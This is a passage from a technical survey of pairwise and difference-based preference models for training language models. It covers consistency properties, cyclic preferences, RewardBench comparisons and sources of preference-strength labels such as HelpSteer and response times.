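Researchers had been training models on two responses at once for over a year before the difference model appeared. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) wanted to choose the best of 11 language models' answers to the same instruction. They argued that such answers often differ only subtly, so scoring each alone would not capture the differences. Their ranker, PairRanker (called PairRM in later papers), is a small model with 400 million parameters. It reads the instruction and two answers, gives each answer a score specific to that pair, and subtracts one score from the other.

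PairRanker thus produces a signed number, but this number is not directly an estimate of log-odds, because the loss acts on each of the two scores and not on their difference. Jiang and colleagues labeled the pairs automatically rather than with human judgments. They used BARTScore, a similarity measure, to compare each candidate with a reference answer, and kept only which candidate scored higher. They then evaluated PairRanker against rankings by ChatGPT. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, compared with 0.41 for the best ranker that scored candidates one at a time.

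In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their 11-billion-parameter ranking model reads a post and two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". For comparison, they trained a model of the same size to read one summary and output "Good" or "Bad", treating every winner as good and every loser as bad. The ranking model agreed with 73.2% of the human labels in the validation data, and the single-summary model agreed with 71.3%. The single-summary model is a poor substitute for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because a good summary counts as bad if it lost to an excellent one. They report that both models were about as accurate as an earlier 6-billion-parameter reward model.

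The ranking model differs less from Wang and colleagues' model than they suggest when they say that theirs outputs a quantity and the ranking model only a category. A language model that answers "A" or "B" first assigns a probability to each answer, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is a signed number. If "A" has a probability of 0.8 and "B" of 0.1, the number is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Training on the correct letter makes this number an estimate of choice log-odds, just as training with the logistic loss does.

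*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) came closer still. Its preference model reads a text and two summaries. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, it scores the pair using the network's raw output for one arbitrarily chosen token. With 3 billion parameters, the model was about 78% accurate, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Wang and colleagues mainly added the pair of penalties and the use of the number to weight training pairs to these designs.

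### Comparisons on RewardBench

On single datasets, reading both responses has raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Two comparisons on a broader test, RewardBench, give conflicting results. RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). A model's overall score is the average of its accuracies in the four categories.

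*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that read both responses and answered "A" or "B". Both had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same large mixture of public preference data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) made a similar comparison with 70 billion parameters and only 6,766 training pairs. Its pair-reading model learned only to name the better response.

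| RewardBench category | 8B, one response | 8B, both responses | 70B, one response | 70B, both responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 65.8 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.7 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 | 97.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 84.7 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 90.0 |

Reading both responses raised the average by 2.4 points in the smaller pair of models and lowered it by 1.5 in the larger pair. The two studies differ almost entirely in the reasoning category, where reading both responses gained 8.3 points in one study and lost 7.0 in the other. They agree fairly well on the remaining categories, where it helped a little on safety, hurt a little on ordinary chat and made almost no difference on hard chat.

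The training data may explain the reversal. Dong and colleagues used a mixture that included comparisons of code and mathematics, whereas the 6,766 pairs came from a general collection of instructions. Perhaps a pair-reading model needs to see many comparisons of solutions before it can judge them, while a reward model needs fewer. But the studies also differ in model size, amount of data and training settings, so the table cannot show which difference caused the reversal.

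Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that reading both responses makes the task harder, because the network must in effect score both responses and compare the scores in one step, while a reward model only has to learn to score. The opposite argument, for the difference model, starts from the observation that people find it easier to judge responses side by side. The evidence so far does not clearly favour either argument, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues warn that their result might reverse on a dataset of a different size or subject.

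Their experiment also comes closest to testing the difference model at a larger scale. The difference model's inventors worked only with 7 billion parameters and say they do not know whether their conclusions hold for larger models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* found that pair-reading models became more accurate from 110 million to 3 billion to 11 billion parameters, but it compared them with a reward model only at 3 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model named a winner instead of passing its last representation to a linear layer, and it had no penalties for inconsistency, so its result is stronger evidence against pair reading in general than against the difference model.

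### Models that write out their comparison

Some 2026 models that read both responses write out an argument before giving a verdict. *RightDiff* (2026) describes one that lists the material differences between two responses, derives criteria from them, and then judges both responses by each criterion. Training rewards the model for finding the differences on a reference list, but only if its final judgement is also correct. This is meant to discourage verdicts based on superficial cues.

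Models that write critiques of two responses before naming a winner are usually trained on a signal as coarse as a binary label. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examines a set-up in which the model receives a reward of 1 if its winner matches the label and 0 otherwise. A model can earn that reward with a poor critique, and the paper shows that critiques and verdicts are often inconsistent. Written reasoning also doesn't always improve the verdict. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model that learned to imitate human justifications before naming a winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, 1.9 points less than one that learned to predict only the winner.

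These models could make a comparison easier to inspect, since a person can read which differences led to the verdict. But neither design trains the model to predict how much better the winner is. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pairwise reward model as one that returns the preferred response, without a number. A developer who wants to weight training pairs by strength of preference would still need a separate measure of it.

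### Computing cost

A difference model has to process a longer input than a reward model, but it can need less computation to compare two responses because it reads the prompt once instead of twice. In Anthropic's dialogues, a prompt averages about 164 tokens and a response about 145, so a reward model reads about 618 tokens per comparison and a difference model about 454, or 27% fewer. This estimate fits the times Wang and colleagues measured for scoring the dataset, which were 20 minutes with the difference model and 27 with the reward model. The saving would largely disappear with short prompts and long responses.

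The difference model took 1 hour and 43 minutes to train, and the reward model took 2 hours and 26 minutes. That ratio is consistent with the difference model processing one input per pair. But the two penalties require it to process the swapped pair and the duplicated response as well, which would roughly triple the work, so the reported time may not include the penalties.

The advantage reverses when there are more responses to compare. $n$ responses form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which means twice as many inputs if the model reads each pair in both orders, while a reward model needs only $n$ scores. Wang and colleagues also used a version of the dataset with six responses per prompt, and therefore 15 pairs. On that version, the difference model took 4 hours and 3 minutes and the reward model took 55 minutes. Both times were still small compared with the 20 hours it took to train the language model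 itself.

For larger sets of responses, the gap becomes a reason to avoid pair-reading models. Dong and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and wanted to find the best and the worst, which takes 16 scores or up to 120 comparisons. They chose their Bradley–Terry model, although the pair-reading one had done better on RewardBench, because it needed fewer evaluations and because they found a single score simpler to correct for response length. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on models that judge generated images, makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where larger groups of outputs allow more exploration but require more scoring.

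If the aim is only to find the best response, a tournament needs far fewer comparisons. Zhao and colleagues compare responses in pairs, then compare the winners until one remains, so $m$ candidates require $m-1$ comparisons. Jiang and colleagues similarly compare the current best response with each remaining candidate in turn. Both methods leave most pairs without a predicted difference, so they are of little use for measuring strength of preference.

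*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids the cost in another way. Its model reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but returns several numbers instead of one. In the simplest case response $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the predicted difference between responses $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ flips the sign exactly, and comparing a response with itself gives zero, so the model needs no penalties to enforce either property. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, the difference between two ordinary scores. The network still runs only once per response, and the remaining arithmetic takes little computation. On RewardBench, the best versions of this model scored 82.3 with 2 billion parameters, compared with 74.9 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. With 8 billion parameters, the lead was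 much smaller, at 91.9 to 90.6. The model made these gains without reading the responses together, which suggests that some of the advantage of pair-reading models may come from dropping the single score.

A difference model also can't score a response on its own, as the standard forms of reinforcement learning require. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline response $b$ for each prompt and scoring $y$ as $f(x, y, b)$. The gap between two such scores depends on the baseline unless the predicted differences are additive, which none of the three losses requires.

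## Consistency rules that a predicted difference can break

Additivity is the strictest of three rules that differences in value always obey. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the rules for any responses $A$, $B$ and $C$ are:

1. Zero for identical responses: $f(A,A) = 0$.
2. Antisymmetry: $f(A,B) = -f(B,A)$.
3. Additivity: $f(A,C) = f(A,B) + f(B,C)$.

A function that obeys the third rule for all responses, including repeated ones, also obeys the other two. Setting all three responses to $A$ gives $f(A,A) = 2f(A,A)$, so $f(A,A)$ is zero. Setting only $C$ to $A$ then gives $f(A,B) + f(B,A) = 0$. The converse is false, because an antisymmetric function can still break the third rule.

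The difference between two reward-model scores always satisfies all three rules, since $r(B)$ cancels when the difference from $A$ to $B$ is added to the one from $B$ to $C$. Every additive function can also be written as a difference of scores. If we pick any baseline response $b$ and define $r(y) = f(y,b)$, the rules give $f(A,B) = f(A,b) + f(b,B) = r(A) - r(B)$. A difference model that obeyed all three rules could therefore express only what a reward model can.

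A pair-reading model without constraints satisfies none of these rules. For six responses it produces 36 outputs, one for each ordered pair and each response paired with itself, and nothing in the architecture ties one output to another. The first two rules reduce the 36 outputs to 15 free numbers, and adding the third, additivity, reduces them to five. Wang and colleagues' training penalties push the model towards the first two rules but not the third.

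### Repairing the order

Shuffling the two responses at random during training reduces the effect of their order but leaves the output highly asymmetric, according to Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. An exact repair is to run the model in both orders and take half the difference:

$$g(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(A,B) - f(B,A)\big).$$

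Swapping $A$ and $B$ swaps the two terms, so $g$ changes sign but keeps its size. For identical responses, the terms cancel and $g$ is zero. The half-trained model in the earlier example gave 1.2 for $A$ followed by $C$ and −0.8 for $C$ followed by $A$. The repaired differences are 1.0 and −1.0. Each original output included a bonus of 0.2 for whichever response came first. If position always adds a fixed bonus like this, the repair removes its effect completely.

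The repair does not remove other errors. If a model adds 0.5 in favour of the longer response in both orders, the repaired difference still includes that 0.5. An error that occurs in only one order is halved. Suppose $C$ contains a mistake that the model detects only when $C$ comes second, so it outputs 2 for $A$ followed by $C$ and 0 for $C$ followed by $A$. The repaired difference is 1, which is consistent but half of what it should be. The repair can also hide a fault. If a model strongly favours whichever response comes first and outputs 3 in both orders, the repaired difference is zero, the same as for a real tie.

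*UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this repair in a system that searches for better prompts without correct answers to check against. A language model acts as judge and rates two responses from 1 to 5, where 5 is a strong preference for the first and 3 is a tie. The system asks in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements, and averages the first rating with 6 minus the second. For example, ratings of 5 and 3 become 4, a slight preference for the first response. If ratings are measured from the tie at 3, this calculation is the formula for $g$.

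### Splitting the differences into two parts

The repair does not make the differences additive. Suppose that a repaired model gives $f(A,B) = 1$, $f(B,C) = 1$ and $f(A,C) = 0.5$. Additivity would require $f(A,C) = 2$. All three signs are consistent with ranking $A$ first, $B$ second and $C$ third, but the model predicts the smallest difference between the best and worst responses. A developer who weighted pairs by these differences would give the clearest pair the least weight.

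*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) splits any antisymmetric set of differences into an additive part and a circular part. The additive part is the set of score gaps closest to the original differences, as measured by the sum of squared errors. When every pair has a difference, each response's score is its mean difference from all the responses, counting zero for itself. Here $A$ scores $(0 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5$, $B$ scores 0 and $C$ scores −0.5.

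| Pair | Predicted difference | Additive part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $B$ over $C$ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $A$ over $C$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The additive part best describes the three predictions on a single scale, and its largest gap is again between $A$ and $C$. In the circular part, $A$ is preferred to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ by 0.5 each, as in rock-paper-scissors. No response comes out ahead overall, because each gains 0.5 against one rival and loses 0.5 against the other.

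The squares of the predictions add up to 2.25, of which the additive part accounts for 1.5 and the circular part for 0.75. A third of the variation therefore does not fit on any single scale. Jiang and colleagues use the size of this remainder to judge how reliable the ranking is. Their example is a panel of gourmets who disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The circular part would be large within each group and small between them. If predicted differences behaved the same way, a developer could trust the large differences but not the order of close rivals.

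### Evidence that the circular part is information

A circular pattern can correctly describe how people choose. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses $A$, $B$, $C$, another third $B$, $C$, $A$, and the rest $C$, $A$, $B$. Two thirds prefer $A$ to $B$, two thirds prefer $B$ to $C$, and two thirds prefer $C$ to $A$. The choice log-odds are 0.69 for each of these comparisons, and the additive part is zero. A reward model could do no better than give all three responses equal scores and predict 50% for every pair, while a model without the additivity constraint could predict the correct 67%. Jiang and colleagues add that even one person's choices can be circular when that person judges on several criteria.

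Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a table of antisymmetric log-odds to professional matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which different strategies counter one another. In their best predictive model, more than 70% of triplets broke the ordering that a single scale of skill implies. In each of these triplets, a player is at least as likely to beat the stronger of two opponents as the weaker one.

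The general preference model brings this freedom to language models while keeping antisymmetry exact. In its simplest form, described earlier, each response gets two numbers and the predicted difference is $a_i b_j - b_i a_j$. If each pair of numbers is a point on a circle of radius 1, at angle $\theta_i$, the formula becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. The full model uses several such circles, weighted according to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with enough numbers per response, the formula can reproduce any antisymmetric table of differences.

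Researchers tested the general preference model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. In one such cycle, $A$ beats $B$ on honesty, $B$ beats $C$ on helpfulness and $C$ beats $A$ on honesty. The model predicted 100% of the preferences in each of four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. This gap is partly expected, because a Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses, and no ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in a cycle right. The datasets were also small, with 216 to 363 instances, and the models were tested on new pairs from the same datasets they had trained on for 50 epochs. The experiment shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common in people's preferences, because the researchers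 created these by switching the criterion between pairs.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles that nobody had built in. They asked seven language models to compare every pair among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete. Across nearly all models and tasks, the violations were too large for one ordering with equal noise to explain, even when the wording and the order of presentation were held fixed. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted new choices better.

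That result shows that cycles can be systematic, but not that they are informative. Two of the four tasks, comparing cities by population and isotopes by half-life, had correct answers. For the model OLMo 3 7B, the best mixture for city populations contained the equivalent of nearly five orderings. Cities have only one order by population, so those cycles were mistakes even though they were systematic. A cycle in a difference model's outputs could likewise come from a systematic fault in the model.

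### What training gains from the extra freedom

Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against each kind of preference model and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to a reference. When the preference models also had 8 billion parameters, training against the general one gave a win rate of 41.5% after three rounds, compared with 38.6% for the other. But it also led to longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 39.0% compared with 40.4%. They suggest that the general preference model may score thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question higher, but the results fit a simple preference for length just as well.

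*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from the same kind of preference model. The method generates eight responses to a prompt and compares each with the other seven on three circles. It averages each response's seven results within a circle, rescales the averages so that no circle dominates, and adds them up using the prompt's weights. The trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward, and its answers were shorter.

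However, the gain is poor evidence that representing cycles helps. The method averages each response's differences from its rivals, which is how the additive scores above were produced, apart from a constant factor. The circular part therefore cancels before it reaches the language model. One circle is enough to represent a cycle, but the win rate with one circle was only 44.2%. Most of the improvement came with additional circles, which suggests that the method helps by separating several aspects of quality and rescaling each. Umer and colleagues caution that the method will amplify any bias in the preference model it starts from.

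Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, object that the general preference model mixes the two parts together. On a single circle, a response beats only those less than half a turn behind it. Three responses in a cycle never fit within half a turn, so no fourth response can beat all three, even if it is plainly the best. More circles allow such a winner in some cases, but Huang and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of circles some cycle still rules one out. Their own model adds the parts explicitly:

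$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is a general preference score. A high enough $r$ lets a response beat every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, they report a gain of 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter model. The separation is not quite exact in practice. The second term is purely circular only if the points spread evenly around their circles, which Huang and colleagues assume and the training does not enforce.

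### Why trade-offs need a single scale

The circular part is a problem because predicted differences are used to compare improvements on different prompts. Suppose that a training step can either replace $C$ with $A$ on one prompt or make an improvement worth 0.8 on another. The direct prediction for the change from $C$ to $A$ is 0.5, so the other improvement looks better. The predictions for going through $B$ add up to 2, so replacing $C$ looks better. Moving from $C$ to $B$, then to $A$, and back to $C$ would give a total predicted gain of 1.5, although the response is the same as at the start. The theorem of Whitfill and Slocum on choosing between models avoids this because it gives every response one value, in a unit that all prompts share.

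One way to do without a scale is to treat training as a game and look for a language model that no other model beats on average. Such a model always exists if it can choose among responses at random; in the three-way cycle above, it would give each response a third of the time. The usual version of the game counts only wins, so it can handle cycles but doesn't measure how strongly one response is preferred to another.

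Strictly defined, preference strength is a difference between two values, so A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C must equal A's advantage over C. In the panel with three rankings, each annotator's preferences may follow this rule, with the cycle appearing only when their votes are pooled. The circular part can therefore help predict which response people will choose, but it doesn't measure how much better any one annotator finds that response. The additive part is the better candidate for weighting pairs by strength, and a large circular part is a sign that one number describes the comparison poorly.

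Even the additive part of a predicted difference may not measure value if some comparisons are noisier than others, as in Savage's example of the pony and the two bicycles.

### When pair data fit a Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues ask what a dataset must look like for a single scale to fit it. Let $P(x,A,B)$ be the frequency with which the data contain prompt $x$ with $A$ as winner and $B$ as loser. The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if and only if some score $r$ satisfies

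$$\log P(x,A,B) - \log P(x,B,A) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

for every pair that the data compare. The left side is the choice log-odds, so the condition is additivity.

One way of collecting data guarantees the condition. If, for each prompt, the winner comes from one pool of responses and the loser from another, with the two draws independent, then the model fits and the score of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

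the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. Suppose that one response makes up 20% of winners and 10% of losers, and another makes up 10% of winners and 20% of losers. Their scores are 0.69 and −0.69. The first beats the second in 4% of all pairs and loses to it in 1%, which gives the 80% that the score gap of 1.39 predicts.

The machine-made pairs for OLMo 3 come close to this design, since a larger model wrote every winner and a smaller one wrote every loser. This nearly guarantees that the data fit a single scale, but the scale measures how much more likely the larger model is to write a response than the smaller one. Consistent predictions don't show whether that difference in likelihood reflects quality.

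Pukdee and colleagues warn about the opposite design, in which someone creates the winner by editing the loser. The two responses are then strongly dependent, which suggests that the model may not fit but doesn't prove it, because independence is sufficient for a fit but not necessary. Pukdee and colleagues also proved that any data that fit the model have the same choice frequencies as some dataset with independent draws.

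If the data do not fit, the compromise that training reaches depends on which comparisons someone happened to collect, because pairs that occur more often count for more. Take the three differences from the earlier example as true choice log-odds, so that judges prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ 73% of the time but $A$ to $C$ only 62% of the time. With unlimited labels, the fitted gaps would be:

| How often the data compare $A$ with $C$ | Gap from $A$ to $B$ | Gap from $A$ to $C$ |
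|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| As often as each other pair | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ten times as often | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The gap from $A$ to $B$ falls by nearly three quarters even though people's judgments of those two responses have not changed. More data would not help. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted the model and 6.6 when they did not, although the learned scores approached the same target in both cases.

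### Near-certain preferences

Additivity lets a model infer preferences for pairs that nobody has compared, but errors also carry over into those inferences. Peng and colleagues compare each new prompt only with the one it came from, and estimate its overall quality by adding the log-odds along the chain of prompts that led to it. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so four steps with a standard error of 0.5 each give a total with a standard error of 1. For that reason, they use the chains only to pick a shortlist, then compare every pair on it and fit a Bradley–Terry model.

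Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that the problem is worst when some preferences are nearly unanimous. Suppose judges almost always prefer $A$ to $B$, and prefer $B$ to $C$ only 2% of the time. Both $A$ and $C$ almost always beat $B$, so the prediction for $A$ against $C$ depends on which of them beats $B$ more often.

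| Chance of preferring $A$ to $B$ | Log-odds | Implied chance of preferring $A$ to $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 99.5% |

A change of two percentage points in the first column moves the predicted probability that $A$ is preferred to $C$ from about 50% to near certainty. Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the last case, but their own formula gives 99.5%. Training does little to determine which row is right. On a pair where the judge chose $A$ over $B$, the loss is 0.02 in the top row and 0.0001 in the bottom one, so two reward models can fit the labels about equally well and still disagree sharply about $A$ and $C$. The predicted difference between $A$ and $B$ is also unstable, more than doubling from the top row to the bottom.

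Xu and Kankanhalli checked for the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, the second was preferred to the third at rates that varied from 0 to 100%, and the first and third were never compared. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps did not occur where the formula predicts, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

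A difference model that need not be additive does not have to pass on such errors, because its output for $A$ and $C$ can differ from the sum of the other two. However, comparisons with $B$ are then no longer guaranteed to be informative about $A$ and $C$. For models that keep a single scale, Xu and Kankanhalli describe a choice between representing near-certain preferences faithfully, which makes other predictions unstable, and deliberately weakening those preferences. They suggest that faithful representation may suit a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while weakening may suit a general-purpose model. They also prove that rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than pairs, though they cost more to collect.

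## Where labels of preference strength come from

Developers need labels that record preference strength to train a model to predict it or to check what the model has learned. They can ask annotators to grade how much better the preferred response is, ask them which of two preferences is stronger, or infer strength from data collected during labelling, such as how long each choice took. Whitfill and Slocum tried another option, willingness to pay.

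### Stated grades

For HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of graded human judgements, annotators read a prompt and two responses. They first scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then compared the two, chose a grade and wrote a justification. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered six grades: −3, −2 and −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better, and 3, 2 and 1 if the second was. They left out a grade for ties so that annotators would look closely for small differences. Annotators could also declare that neither response was valid if both were so bad that choosing between them would be pointless.

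The written guidelines ranked following the prompt's instructions first, then factual correctness, formatting and clarity. A grade therefore measures how far apart two responses are by the standards of Nvidia, the chip company that created the dataset. This may differ from how strongly the annotator personally prefers one of them.

Three to five annotators graded each pair independently. The researchers kept the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. If those three grades spanned more than two points, the researchers discarded the pair as disputed. For example, they would discard a pair with grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This step removed 10% of the pairs. The researchers also discarded the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to 0, which left 7,118 pairs.

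They measured agreement with weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance between two annotators' grades for the same pair. Kappa is 1 if annotators always give the same grade and 0 if they agree no better than chance.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All grades | 0.489 |
| Three closest grades, without disputed pairs | 0.843 |
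| The same, without pairs that average 0 | 0.878 |

In the raw data, annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Selection accounts for most of the rise to the final kappa of 0.878, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take as a sign of good reliability. Three grades within two points of one another can favour different responses only if each is 1 or −1, and such grades average to about 0. After both filters, the three remaining annotators therefore always agree on the winner. This agreement alone would produce a kappa of roughly 0.8, even if each annotator had chosen between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" at random. The final kappa is therefore weak evidence that annotators agree about strength.

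The test for disputed pairs also depends on how many people graded the pair. Among five annotators, at least three must favour the same response, and three grades on the same side of the scale never span more than two points. A pair with five valid grades therefore never fails. If three people grade a pair −3 and two grade it 3, the dataset records −3, "much better", and omits the two equally strong grades for the other response.

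### The weak preferences that filtering removes

If a pair's three grades average to about 0, all three annotators chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better. Discarding such a pair makes sense when predicting the winner, because its label is close to random. But it is a good example for predicting strength, because all three annotators agreed that the difference was small.

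Before this last filter, 22% of the pairs had an overall grade of 0, 33% were "slightly better" in one direction, and 45% were "better" or "much better". The filter removes all the pairs graded 0, which are two fifths of those graded -1, 0 or 1. A strength predictor trained on the rest has no examples whose correct difference is close to zero, so it has to extrapolate on near ties, even though those are the pairs a developer would most want to give little weight.

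The surviving grades contain more detail than separate scores for each response. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, and 93.4% of the strong preferences were between responses whose scores differed by three or four points. The annotators had scored both responses just before comparing them, so this agreement is not an independent check.

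### Grades from specialists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six grades for 40,476 pairs, compared with 9,125 in the earlier dataset, counting those with an overall grade of 0. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge pairs in any of the 13 languages other than English.

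Weighted kappa was 0.890 after filtering, but the filter again kept the three closest grades and discarded disputed pairs, so this figure has the same weakness as the earlier one. The researchers released the pairs with an overall grade of 0, which is a more useful change for anyone studying preference strength. They did not train their own reward models on these pairs, but others can.

The larger dataset also made it possible to compare how different groups of annotators use the scale. In some subsets, the most common grades were near 2 and −2, and in others they were near 0.

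| Pairs | Company managing the annotators | Source of prompts | Most common overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near 2 and −2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 2 and −2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, other languages | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

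Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements than Translated's annotators do. Alternatively, prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations from before April 2023, may be easier, so that models differ less in how well they answer them. Neither explains the whole table, because HelpSteer2-Preference and the code subset used the same company and the same source of prompts but show different patterns.

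A grade of 2 may not represent the same difference in quality in every subset. If Scale AI's annotators chose stronger labels for the same difference, a model trained on all the grades together would learn to predict larger differences between English answers than between Chinese answers that differ just as much in quality.

### Ranking comparisons by indirect signals

Stated grades take extra effort to collect, and people may misjudge how strong their own preferences are. Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to learn preference strength from indirect signals, such as response time. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. But a choice that took 20 seconds may be quick for one annotator and slow for another, and a long text takes more time to read even when the choice is easy.

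ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and uses only their order. It assumes that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, but not that a choice made in half the time reflects a preference twice as strong. If one annotator took twice as long over everything, the rankings would stay the same.

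Training starts by sorting the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest. Each comparison $j$ has a score gap $s_j$, which is the reward model's score for the winner minus its score for the loser. At the end of the list, the method adds an anchor, an artificial item whose gap is always 0. The Plackett–Luce model then treats the ranking as a series of picks, in which the chance of picking comparison $j$ next is

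$$P(j) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}},$$

with the sum running over all items not yet picked, including the anchor. Multiplying the chances of all the picks gives the probability of the whole ranking, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

Suppose one annotator made four choices, in 8, 15, 22 and 40 seconds, and a half-trained reward model gives these gaps:

| Comparison | Time | Score gap | Chance of being picked next |
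|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 seconds | 2.0 | 55% |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 0.5 | 28% |
| 3 | 22 seconds | 1.0 | 63% |
| 4 | 40 seconds | −0.5 | 38% |
| Anchor | None | 0 | 100% |

The product of the chances is 0.036, so the loss is about 3.3. The model wrongly predicts a smaller gap for comparison 2 than for comparison 3, although the annotator chose faster in comparison 2, and it predicts the wrong preference in comparison 4. Swapping the predicted gaps of comparisons 2 and 3 would lower the loss to about 3.0. It would not change the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gaps and not on which comparison each belongs to.

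The model learns which response won from the anchor. Without it, the loss would depend only on how the gaps compare with one another, and gaps that were all negative could fit the ranking perfectly. The anchor has a gap of 0 and every comparison should rank above it, so the loss pushes every gap to be positive. In the last pick, only comparison 4 and the anchor remain, and the chance of picking comparison 4 is $\sigma(-0.5)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. For a group with one comparison, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix in pairs that have no signal of strength.

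Kaufmann and colleagues used the method to train reward models. But the loss needs only one signed number per pair, so a developer could also use it to train a difference model.

The researchers first tested ResponseRank on artificial data with known true values and simulated response times. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five groups, and each group had its own random speed, as different annotators would. When the simulated choices and times had no other noise, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model picked the better item in 77.7% of test pairs, and ResponseRank did so in 82.1%. When the researchers ranked all the comparisons together instead of within groups, accuracy fell to 73.3%, so using response times this way was worse than not using them. With noisier times from a standard psychological model of decisions, ResponseRank's gain over Bradley–Terry shrank from 4.4 percentage points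 to 1.4.

### Which signals helped on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, whose records include response times, stated strengths and four annotators' judgements of every pair. To imitate an ordinary dataset, they drew one of the four judgements at random as the label for the winner. They tried three signals of strength:

- Response time was the total time an annotator spent on the pair. The researchers grouped comparisons by annotator and text length.
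- Stated strength was the annotator's own mark of a slight or a clear preference. They grouped these comparisons by annotator.
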